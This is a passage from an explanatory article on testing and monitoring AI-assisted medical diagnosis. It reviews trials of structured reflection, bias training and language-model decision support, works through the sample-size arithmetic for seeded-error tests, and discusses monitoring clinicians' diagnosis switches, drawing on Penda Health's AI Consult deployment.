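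The puzzle group also spent less time on the photographs, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of reflection from the benefit of looking longer. This is a serious problem for the method. Mamede and Schmidt cite a study in which going through a case a second time improved diagnoses as much as structured reflection did. Lambe and colleagues call for trials that separate the two. They add that overlapping research teams carried out four of the five reflection studies they reviewed, all of which found some benefit.

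Other researchers have found no benefit. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, neither a short nor a long version of the procedure was more accurate than first impressions. A study of almost 400 clinicians in emergency and internal medicine, led by Jonathan Ilgen, also found no improvement. Its participants first listed the three most likely diagnoses, then the findings that did and did not fit each one.

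Mamede and Schmidt object that choosing all the candidate diagnoses before examining the evidence leaves clinicians little room for new ideas. In their procedure, the clinician generates each alternative from the findings that the previous diagnosis failed to explain. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and they agree that researchers still need to test different instructions.

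Better evidence supports reflecting after a first diagnosis. Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 31 empirical studies and found the clearest benefits when clinicians checked a diagnosis they had already made against evidence from the case. In two studies of students reading heart tracings, listing the features before naming a diagnosis was no better than pattern recognition. Students who listed features first also reported more features of wrong diagnoses. Naming a diagnosis and then checking it against the features worked better than either method. This order suits a clinician-first workflow, in which the software can prompt clinicians to reflect after they record a diagnosis and before it shows the AI's.

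### Prompts delivered by an AI

Reflecting for three and a half minutes on every patient would take two hours and 20 minutes of a 40-patient shift. Clinicians therefore need a way to choose which cases to reflect on, and their confidence is a poor guide. Disagreement with an independent AI might be a better one. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the clinician and the AI disagree on 28, including 19 of the clinician's 25 mistakes. Reflecting on only those 28 would take 98 minutes instead of 350.

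An AI can prompt the clinician by asking what else could explain the findings, by arguing against the leading diagnosis, or by setting out the evidence for and against each option. Some recent systems include such prompts. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations, the screen showed a brief rationale for each suggested disease and questions to ask. Correct first answers rose from 47.8% to 57.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues' version of GPT-4 criticised each of the physician's diagnoses. Neither trial tested a version without these features, so their contribution is unknown.

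Many trials of language models also include structured reflection that routine practice lacks. Goh and colleagues asked physicians in both groups to list three diagnoses with the findings for and against each, a procedure similar to the one in Ilgen's study. The trial therefore measured what GPT-4 added for physicians who were already weighing alternatives in writing. The model might help more, or mislead more, when physicians aren't asked to make such a list.

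The simplest prompt is to show clinicians a second opinion after they have answered, then let them revise their answer. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult cases with 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists in France. One group saw suggestions that GPT-5 had prepared in advance.

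| Right diagnosis among the clinician's top three | |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 37.2% |
| AI group, before seeing the suggestion | 25.4% |
| AI group, after seeing it | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The AI group's final answers scored 20 points higher than the other group's. That difference is a fair estimate of the benefit, but the 32 points by which the AI group improved is not, because that group's first answers were worse than the other group's only answers. The clinicians may have tried less hard at first because they knew help was coming. If so, a hospital that records a first diagnosis cannot assume it shows the clinician's best unaided work.

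When the clinician was wrong and GPT-5 was right, clinicians corrected 85 of 178 answers (48%). Only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 appear to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, because an increase from 69 correct answers to 153 roughly matches the reported rise in accuracy. If so, the rate of harmful switches when only the clinician was right would be higher than one in 69, though still based on a single switch.

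The 93 uncorrected answers are where a better prompt could help most. An argument against the clinician's diagnosis might persuade some of them to change it, but a language model can also argue fluently against a correct diagnosis. The example of 100 cases shows how much depends on when it argues:

- If the AI challenges every diagnosis, it challenges 75 correct ones and 25 wrong ones. The clinician must correct wrong diagnoses more than 75/25, or three, times as readily as they abandon correct ones, or the challenges will do more harm than good.
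- If an independent AI challenges only the diagnoses it disagrees with, it challenges 9 correct ones and 19 wrong ones. The clinician then benefits even if they correct wrong diagnoses only half as readily as they abandon correct ones, since 9/19 is about 0.47.

A designer should therefore be wary of software that challenges the doctor's diagnosis in every case. For the man with chest pain, a prompt might appear only if the doctor has recorded "heart attack" and the AI, without being given that diagnosis, favours a torn aorta. The prompt could ask the doctor which findings a heart attack does not explain, then suggest measuring the blood pressure in both arms. This would combine structured reflection with a finding that distinguishes the two diseases, but this proposal has not been tested.

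### Courses on the names of biases

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, has argued for teaching medical students about cognitive bias early in their training. He has catalogued 32 biases that can affect diagnosis. Students would learn to recognise them, monitor their own thinking and use a strategy to counter each one. For example, a student who finds one fracture on an X-ray would look for a second.

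Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested teaching about bias on final-year students at McMaster University during a four-week emergency rotation. In the first week, 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar with practice cases and feedback. Another 46 students, on later rotations, were given that time for private study. The seminar covered availability bias and search satisficing, which means stopping the search after finding one abnormality. The students took the test more than three weeks later, as part of their end-of-rotation examination.

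| | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Gave a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Students in both groups were more likely to name a second diagnosis in cases that had none than to look for one in cases that had one. They were willing to keep searching, but they did not know what to look for or when to stop, which a reminder about bias does not teach.

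The trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers also did not randomise the students, and the seminar group may have been stronger to begin with. On cases with a single abnormality, 77% of the seminar group identified it, compared with 55% of the other students. This difference would have favoured the seminar, which still showed no clear benefit. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that experts might gain more than novices from such training, because experts rely more on fast pattern recognition.

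Lambe and colleagues found similar results when they reviewed six other courses, most of them single seminars. The courses improved scores on tests of knowledge about bias or thinking style, but the studies that measured diagnostic accuracy, error identification or the use of mental shortcuts found no significant effect. A hospital that evaluates its course with a quiz about biases could therefore conclude that the course works when it has not improved diagnosis.

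Graber and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive interventions to reduce diagnostic error*, found that many proposed remedies were untested and that most tests involved trainees in artificial settings. Later reviews are more negative about training clinicians to recognise biases. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes that such training does not reduce errors, whereas helping clinicians reorganise their knowledge brings small but consistent benefits. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* also reports that courses on reasoning and bias have little or no effect.

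### Teaching what separates similar diseases

The alternative is to teach the findings that distinguish diseases with similar symptoms. In the 2020 trial by Mamede and colleagues, Brazilian residents practised this on diseases that cause jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. Those who practised on the relevant diseases were later more accurate on cases that followed a misleading example. They also gave that example's diagnosis half as often as the other residents did, an average of 0.30 times in three cases compared with 0.60.

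This randomised trial measured diagnoses, so it is stronger evidence than a course evaluation. But even the residents with the relevant practice scored only 0.40 out of 1, and the researchers tested them after only one week. Mamede and colleagues compare the training to a vaccine that partially protects against specific diseases and may need repeating. Each group of diseases takes two hours, so ten groups would take 20 hours, as long as the AI course that Qazi and colleagues' physicians took. A hospital could start with the diseases that its own clinicians and software most often confuse.

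Reflection exercises can also improve later diagnoses. Mamede and Schmidt describe an experiment in which fourth-year students practised on cases of chest pain and jaundice. Those who used structured reflection did worse than the others on an immediate test but better on new cases a week later. In further experiments, students learned more when they were given the diagnoses to consider, or a table completed by an expert, than when they had to think of the diagnoses themselves. An AI could write such tables cheaply, but an expert would need to check each one because a wrong table would teach the wrong distinctions.

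Teaching the procedure does not ensure that clinicians use it later. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* tested 56 residents after a learning phase in which one group explained the reflection procedure on video. Most of the explanations analysed were perfect. Yet this group was no more accurate than the control group, spent no longer on the cases and was no more likely to mention contradictory evidence while thinking aloud. The residents apparently understood the procedure but did not apply it, which is a reason to build the steps into the software.

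### Training physicians to use language models

Courses on AI teach what a model can do, how to question it and how to check its answers. The main trial cited in their favour is *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (Pakistan, 2025). Physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, far more than those without it, and both groups took about ten minutes per case. The researchers conclude that the result underlines a "critical need for AI education".

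The trial does not measure the benefit of training, because both groups had taken the course and differed only in their access to the model. The researchers would also have needed a group of untrained physicians with access to the model. The benefit would then be the difference between that group's score and the 71% scored by trained physicians with access. Goh and colleagues' physicians cannot stand in for the untrained group, because they had much less room to improve and worked in a different country.

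The kidney trial suggests that clinicians do not always need a long course. About 40% of its participants never used language models, yet the AI group did 20 points better than the group without AI. The benefit did not differ significantly between frequent users and non-users, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference. In Cusacovich and colleagues' trial, physicians gained 12 points after a 30-minute introduction to the simulator. The software in both trials presented its suggestions without being prompted. Physicians who have to write their own prompts, as those in Goh and colleagues' study did, would probably benefit more from training in prompting.

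Clinicians who learn to ask good questions may still not notice wrong answers. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had learned to evaluate a model's output, but errors in its advice still lowered their scores. A course might do more to prevent this if it included wrong suggestions about specific diseases and taught the findings that show that they are wrong, as Mamede and colleagues did for misleading examples.

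## Testing a workflow before and after it reaches patients

A hospital can test a diagnostic AI workflow in five steps:

1. Estimate how accurate the clinicians and the AI are on the hospital's own cases.
2. Find the cases in which they disagree, and establish who was right.
3. Choose a workflow that suits the result.
4. Test that workflow with seeded errors, and compare it with clinicians working unaided.
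5. Monitor switches once clinicians use it with patients.

Published trials can't replace these steps, because the benefit depends on how good the local clinicians are and which of their patients the AI gets wrong.

### Accuracy and disagreement on local cases

The hospital could start with 300 recent patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed by tests or follow-up. For each patient, the AI should receive only what was in the record when the AI's suggestion would have appeared, without the clinician's diagnosis. Staff then sort the cases by whether both, only the clinician, only the AI, or neither was right. If only the clinician was right in 27 of the 300 (9%), the true share is probably between 6% and 13%.

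Old records often don't show what the clinician thought early in the visit. Shadow mode avoids this problem by running the AI on current patients and logging its answers without showing them to anyone. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a shadow mode into AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks clinicians' notes as they write. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues used it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) to see what alerts the tool would have given clinicians who didn't have it.

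Deciding who was right can be difficult. When two physicians independently reviewed the same Penda visit, they agreed on whether the diagnosis contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.23). A hospital should therefore use confirmed outcomes where it can, and otherwise at least two reviewers who don't know which answer came from the AI.

Who reviews the tool also matters. Penda's quality team audited 100 uses of an earlier version of AI Consult and judged none of its responses harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics using the tool between July and September 2024, and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). If 7.8% of the responses in Penda's audit had been harmful, the chance of finding none would have been less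 than one in 1,000. The panel may have been stricter, or the cases or software may have changed. Either way, a hospital should not leave the whole review to the team that introduced the software.

### Four zones for choosing a workflow

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose a framework of four zones, based on the relative accuracy of the clinician and the AI and on whether they make errors on the same cases. The table uses invented figures for 100 cases to show why both factors matter. Its first row repeats the earlier 100-case example. The last column shows the score someone would get if they always knew whether to believe the clinician or the AI.

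| | Both right | Only clinician right | Only AI right | Neither right | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate, errors mostly differ | 66 | 9 | 19 | 6 | 94 |
| AI more accurate, errors mostly coincide | 74 | 1 | 11 | 14 | 86 |
| Clinician more accurate, errors mostly differ | 66 | 19 | 9 | 6 | 94 |
| Clinician more accurate, errors mostly coincide | 74 | 11 | 1 | 14 | 86 |

In every row, the more accurate of the two gets 85 cases right. Combining their opinions can add as many as nine correct diagnoses if they err on different cases, but only one if they err on the same cases.

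If the AI is more accurate than the clinician but they make different errors, the hospital has good reason to keep their opinions independent and review the disagreements. If they mostly make the same errors, the AI is right in 11 of 12 disagreements, so a clinician who overrides it will usually be wrong. The clinician can then help more by gathering information that the AI lacks. Agreement is also less reassuring, because both are wrong in 14 of the other 88 cases, where they agree. Rechecking the AI's answer won't reveal those mistakes, though another test might.

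If the clinician is more accurate than the AI and the two make different errors, the AI works best as a second reader. If they make mostly the same errors, then out of 100 diagnoses the AI can correct one and could lead the clinician to change 11 from right to wrong, so it is hardly worth buying for this purpose.

According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that when AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. The first row is compatible with that, since the clinician in the earlier example made 84 correct diagnoses with the AI's help and the AI alone made 85. But the clinician was right in nine cases that the AI got wrong, and a workflow that identified even a few of them would get more diagnoses right than the AI alone. The hospital can use its own test to find out whether such a workflow exists.

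The same software can fall into different zones depending on the complaint or on whether the clinician is a trainee or a specialist. A hospital should therefore group its cases by complaint and clinician seniority, though 300 cases are too few to split into many subgroups.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a new workflow halves harmful switches, from 33% to 17% of the cases in which only the clinician was right at first. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the test's power), and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of such cases needed in each is approximately

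n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.83) / 0.16² ≈ 111.

If these cases make up 9% of ordinary ones, each group needs 111/0.09, or about 1,230 ordinary cases. This is why researchers seed errors.

The formula treats every case as independent, but one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other. To allow for this clustering, researchers multiply the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of relevant cases per clinician and ρ measures how alike one clinician's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different clinicians' decisions) to 1 (identical).

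Suppose each clinician sees eight seeded errors and would have diagnosed six of those cases correctly unaided, so m is 6.

| | Relevant cases per group | Clinicians per group | Ordinary cases per group without seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 111 | 19 | 1,230 |
| ρ = 0.05 (design effect 1.25) | 139 | 24 | 1,540 |
| ρ = 0.10 (design effect 1.5) | 167 | 28 | 1,850 |

In *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, Marcin, Hautz and colleagues (2023) planned a trial in Swiss emergency departments and assumed correlations of 0.01 to 0.05 between patients treated in the same department. Clinicians may differ more than departments do in how readily they follow an AI, so a hospital should estimate this correlation (ρ) for its clinicians from a small pilot.

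The test must also include correct suggestions, or a workflow that made clinicians ignore the AI would look perfect. In the 100-case example, halving harmful switches is no longer worthwhile if it also prevents one in eight helpful switches, lowering them from 63% to 55% of the cases in which only the AI was right. By the same formula, detecting that fall takes about 600 such cases per group, more than five times as many as detecting the benefit. A small test can therefore show that a remedy reduces harmful switches without showing that it does more good than harm.

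A third group should diagnose the same cases unaided, to show how many of the AI's mistakes clinicians would have made anyway.

### What seeding distorts

Seeding errors makes the AI less accurate in the test than in practice. If eight of 24 suggestions are wrong, the error rate is a third, compared with 15% in the 100-case example. Clinicians may grow suspicious and catch mistakes they would miss on an ordinary day. The order of the suggestions also matters. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the later errors more persuasive.

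Overall accuracy in a seeded test therefore does not predict accuracy in practice. The hospital should measure the rates of helpful and harmful switches separately, then apply them to its own mix of cases. With the mix in the first row of the zones table, the net gain per 100 patients is 19 times the rate of helpful switches minus 9 times the rate of harmful ones. This calculation still assumes that the rates would stay the same if errors were rarer.

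Invented errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. The hospital can avoid this by using mistakes the AI made on local cases during the first two steps. These should include omissions, such as a list of possible diagnoses for chest pain that leaves out a torn aorta. Seeded errors belong in vignettes or simulations, because a wrong suggestion in a real patient's record could injure someone.

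### From vignettes to an emergency department

A workflow that passes such a test may still fail with patients. The program Isabel lengthened paediatricians' and students' lists of possible diagnoses in written cases, but had no clear effect in the best trial of its use in practice. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) report this Swiss trial, DDX-BRO ("differential diagnosis broadening"), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*.

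Four emergency departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel. The 1,204 patients had fever, abdominal pain, fainting or vague symptoms, which many diseases can cause. In the Isabel periods, nurses urged resident physicians to consult it right after the history and examination. Patients met the main outcome, "diagnostic quality risk", if they needed unplanned medical care, had their diagnosis changed or died within 14 days, or if they unexpectedly went to intensive care within a day of admission.

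| | With Isabel | Without Isabel |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic quality risk | 100 of 559 (18%) | 119 of 645 (18%) |
| Diagnosis changed by day 14 | 7% | 9% |
| Unplanned care within 14 days | 12% | 11% |
| No further diagnosis listed at discharge | 79% | 78% |
| One further diagnosis | 11% | 10% |
| Two further diagnoses | 8% | 10% |
| Three or more further diagnoses | 2% | 2% |
| CT scan | 40% | 38% |

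After adjustment, the odds ratio for diagnostic quality risk was 0.96, with a plausible range from 0.71 to 1.30. If the risk without Isabel is 18%, the risk with it could be from about 14% to 23%. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest benefit or some harm.

The physicians listed no more diagnoses with Isabel than without it. These lists could miss diagnoses that Isabel led them to consider, because the physicians wrote them when the patient left the department, after tests had ruled out some of the alternatives. But physicians with Isabel ordered CT scans, ultrasound and blood tests about as often as those without it, so there is little sign that they investigated more.

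The main outcome may also have hidden an improvement, because patients can return to hospital for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. When specialists reviewed 100 of the records in full, they found a missed diagnostic opportunity in 54% of the patients counted as at risk and in 4% of the others. The outcome is therefore useful, but the reviewers found no diagnostic failure in nearly half of the patients it flagged, so software that prevented some missed diagnoses would change the total only slightly.

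Hautz and colleagues suggest several reasons why results from vignettes did not carry over. A vignette supplies the relevant findings, so doctors can only make mistakes in reasoning. In an emergency department, they can also fail to collect information, and they are interrupted while caring for several patients at once. The residents in the trial also discussed every patient with a senior doctor, who may have supplied the alternatives Isabel would have added. Isabel is not a language model, so a current system might do better, but doctors using it would face the same interruptions.

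### Looking for the AI's influence in doctors' notes

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a different way to look for anchoring in practice. In this trial in China, 111 specialists saw 2,069 patients, two thirds of whom had first described their symptoms to a chatbot. The chatbot wrote a report with one to three possible diagnoses, which the specialist read on the patient's phone for an average of 15 seconds just before the consultation.

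The researchers trained a program to tell the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from the notes of those who had not. They had 876 notes, 576 of them from chatbot users, and set aside a third of the notes for testing. The program did about as well as tossing a coin, scoring 0.57 on a measure that combines how many of the chatbot users' notes it found with how often it was right when it labelled a note as theirs.

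The result suggests that specialists did not copy the reports wholesale, though showing the reports only on a phone was meant to prevent copying. It is much weaker evidence about anchoring. At the 3% rate of harmful switches in the 100-case example, about 17 of the 576 notes would have changed, too few for such a program to detect. The researchers also compared how many diagnoses, tests and treatments the specialists recorded, but those numbers stay the same when a doctor replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

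Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence specialists. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Consultations were also 29% shorter, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. The specialists may have saved time on routine questions or stopped looking for other diagnoses sooner.

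The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 67% of the notes examined. In most of the other notes, the specialist had recorded no diagnosis, and few disagreed outright. The 67% doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced the specialists, because it isn't known how often they would have agreed without seeing its report. A better trial would have every patient use the chatbot, hide half of the reports from the specialists, and compare how often the diagnoses agreed with and without the report. Reviewers could then check whether any extra agreement came from correct or incorrect suggestions.

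### Language models in routine care

The largest studies of a language model in routine diagnosis come from Penda. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. AI Consult reads each part of the record when the clinician finishes it and responds with green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, or red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician therefore writes first, but the AI's response is based on what the clinician has written.

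In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of those visits. The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it.

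Part of this improvement may reflect more complete notes. The tool prompts clinicians to record missing information, and errors of history and examination fell the most, by 32%. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

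Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial with 103 of Penda's clinical officers and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
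|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, meaning lower odds of failure with the tool, although the raw percentages did not favour it. The plausible range, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no effect. The adjustment allowed for differences between clinics and clinicians. Patients were spread unevenly, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group but 9% of the other group. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

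Reviewers again rated the diagnoses in the notes as more appropriate when clinicians had the tool. Both studies found better notes but no clear benefit to patients. A hospital that measures only the quality of its notes could therefore overestimate how much the software helps patients, while one that measures only deaths and admissions would probably see no effect.

The trial also shows that clinicians in this workflow erred far more often by neglecting good advice than by following bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those must have involved good advice, since the panel judged the advice good in all but 82 alerts.

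Penda also found problems that no vignette would have revealed. In an early design, the AI checked the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable changing it. Later, when many clinicians used the tool at once, it responded too slowly to be useful. A hospital should therefore watch clinicians use the software on a normal working day before judging the workflow.

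### Monitoring switches in use

Reviewers can count switches only if the software stores the clinician's first diagnosis, the AI's suggestion and the final diagnosis, with the time of each. They then establish which diagnosis was right, but they don't need to examine every case. At the rates in the 100-case example, 1,000 patients produce 280 initial disagreements. Reviewing these disagreements covers every switch and every good suggestion that the clinician ignored. It misses the 60 patients for whom the clinician and the AI made the same mistake, so reviewers should also check a random sample of agreements.

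Monthly figures will vary by chance. With 1,000 patients, a harmful switch is possible in only about 90 cases, so a true rate of 33% could appear as anything from about 24% to 43%. The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it change or suspend the workflow, and combine several months of data before concluding that a small change is real.

The review of 1,469 Kenyan records comes close to such a count. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes. Some of these may not have been switches, because the clinician may have already written the same thing. In 118 cases, the tool's advice helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their first notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases, so they can accept a large share of harmful advice even when they change few notes overall.

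Penda monitors the share of visits in which the AI's last response was still red. At first this was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those whose alerts were hidden, so the alerts were having little effect. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% for clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% for the others.

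This figure helps identify alerts that clinicians ignore, but it is risky to use as a target because a clinician can reduce it to zero by obeying every alert, including the wrong ones. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits in which the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% of those left in green, but they found no diagnostic error in the other 54% of visits left in red. A hospital that rewards clinicians for clearing alerts should also count harmful switches.

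Clinicians' first answers can also change as they get used to the software. At Penda, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have just learned how to avoid a red response. In either case, a first answer recorded after months of use no longer shows how the clinician would have worked without AI. Hiding the suggestions in a small random share of low-risk cases would still allow a comparison between cases with and without them.

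AI Consult can switch to a new model without being rebuilt. But the new model may be wrong about different patients than the old one, even if it is more accurate overall, and this could move the software into another zone. The hospital should run each new version in shadow mode and repeat at least the first two steps before clinicians see its suggestions.
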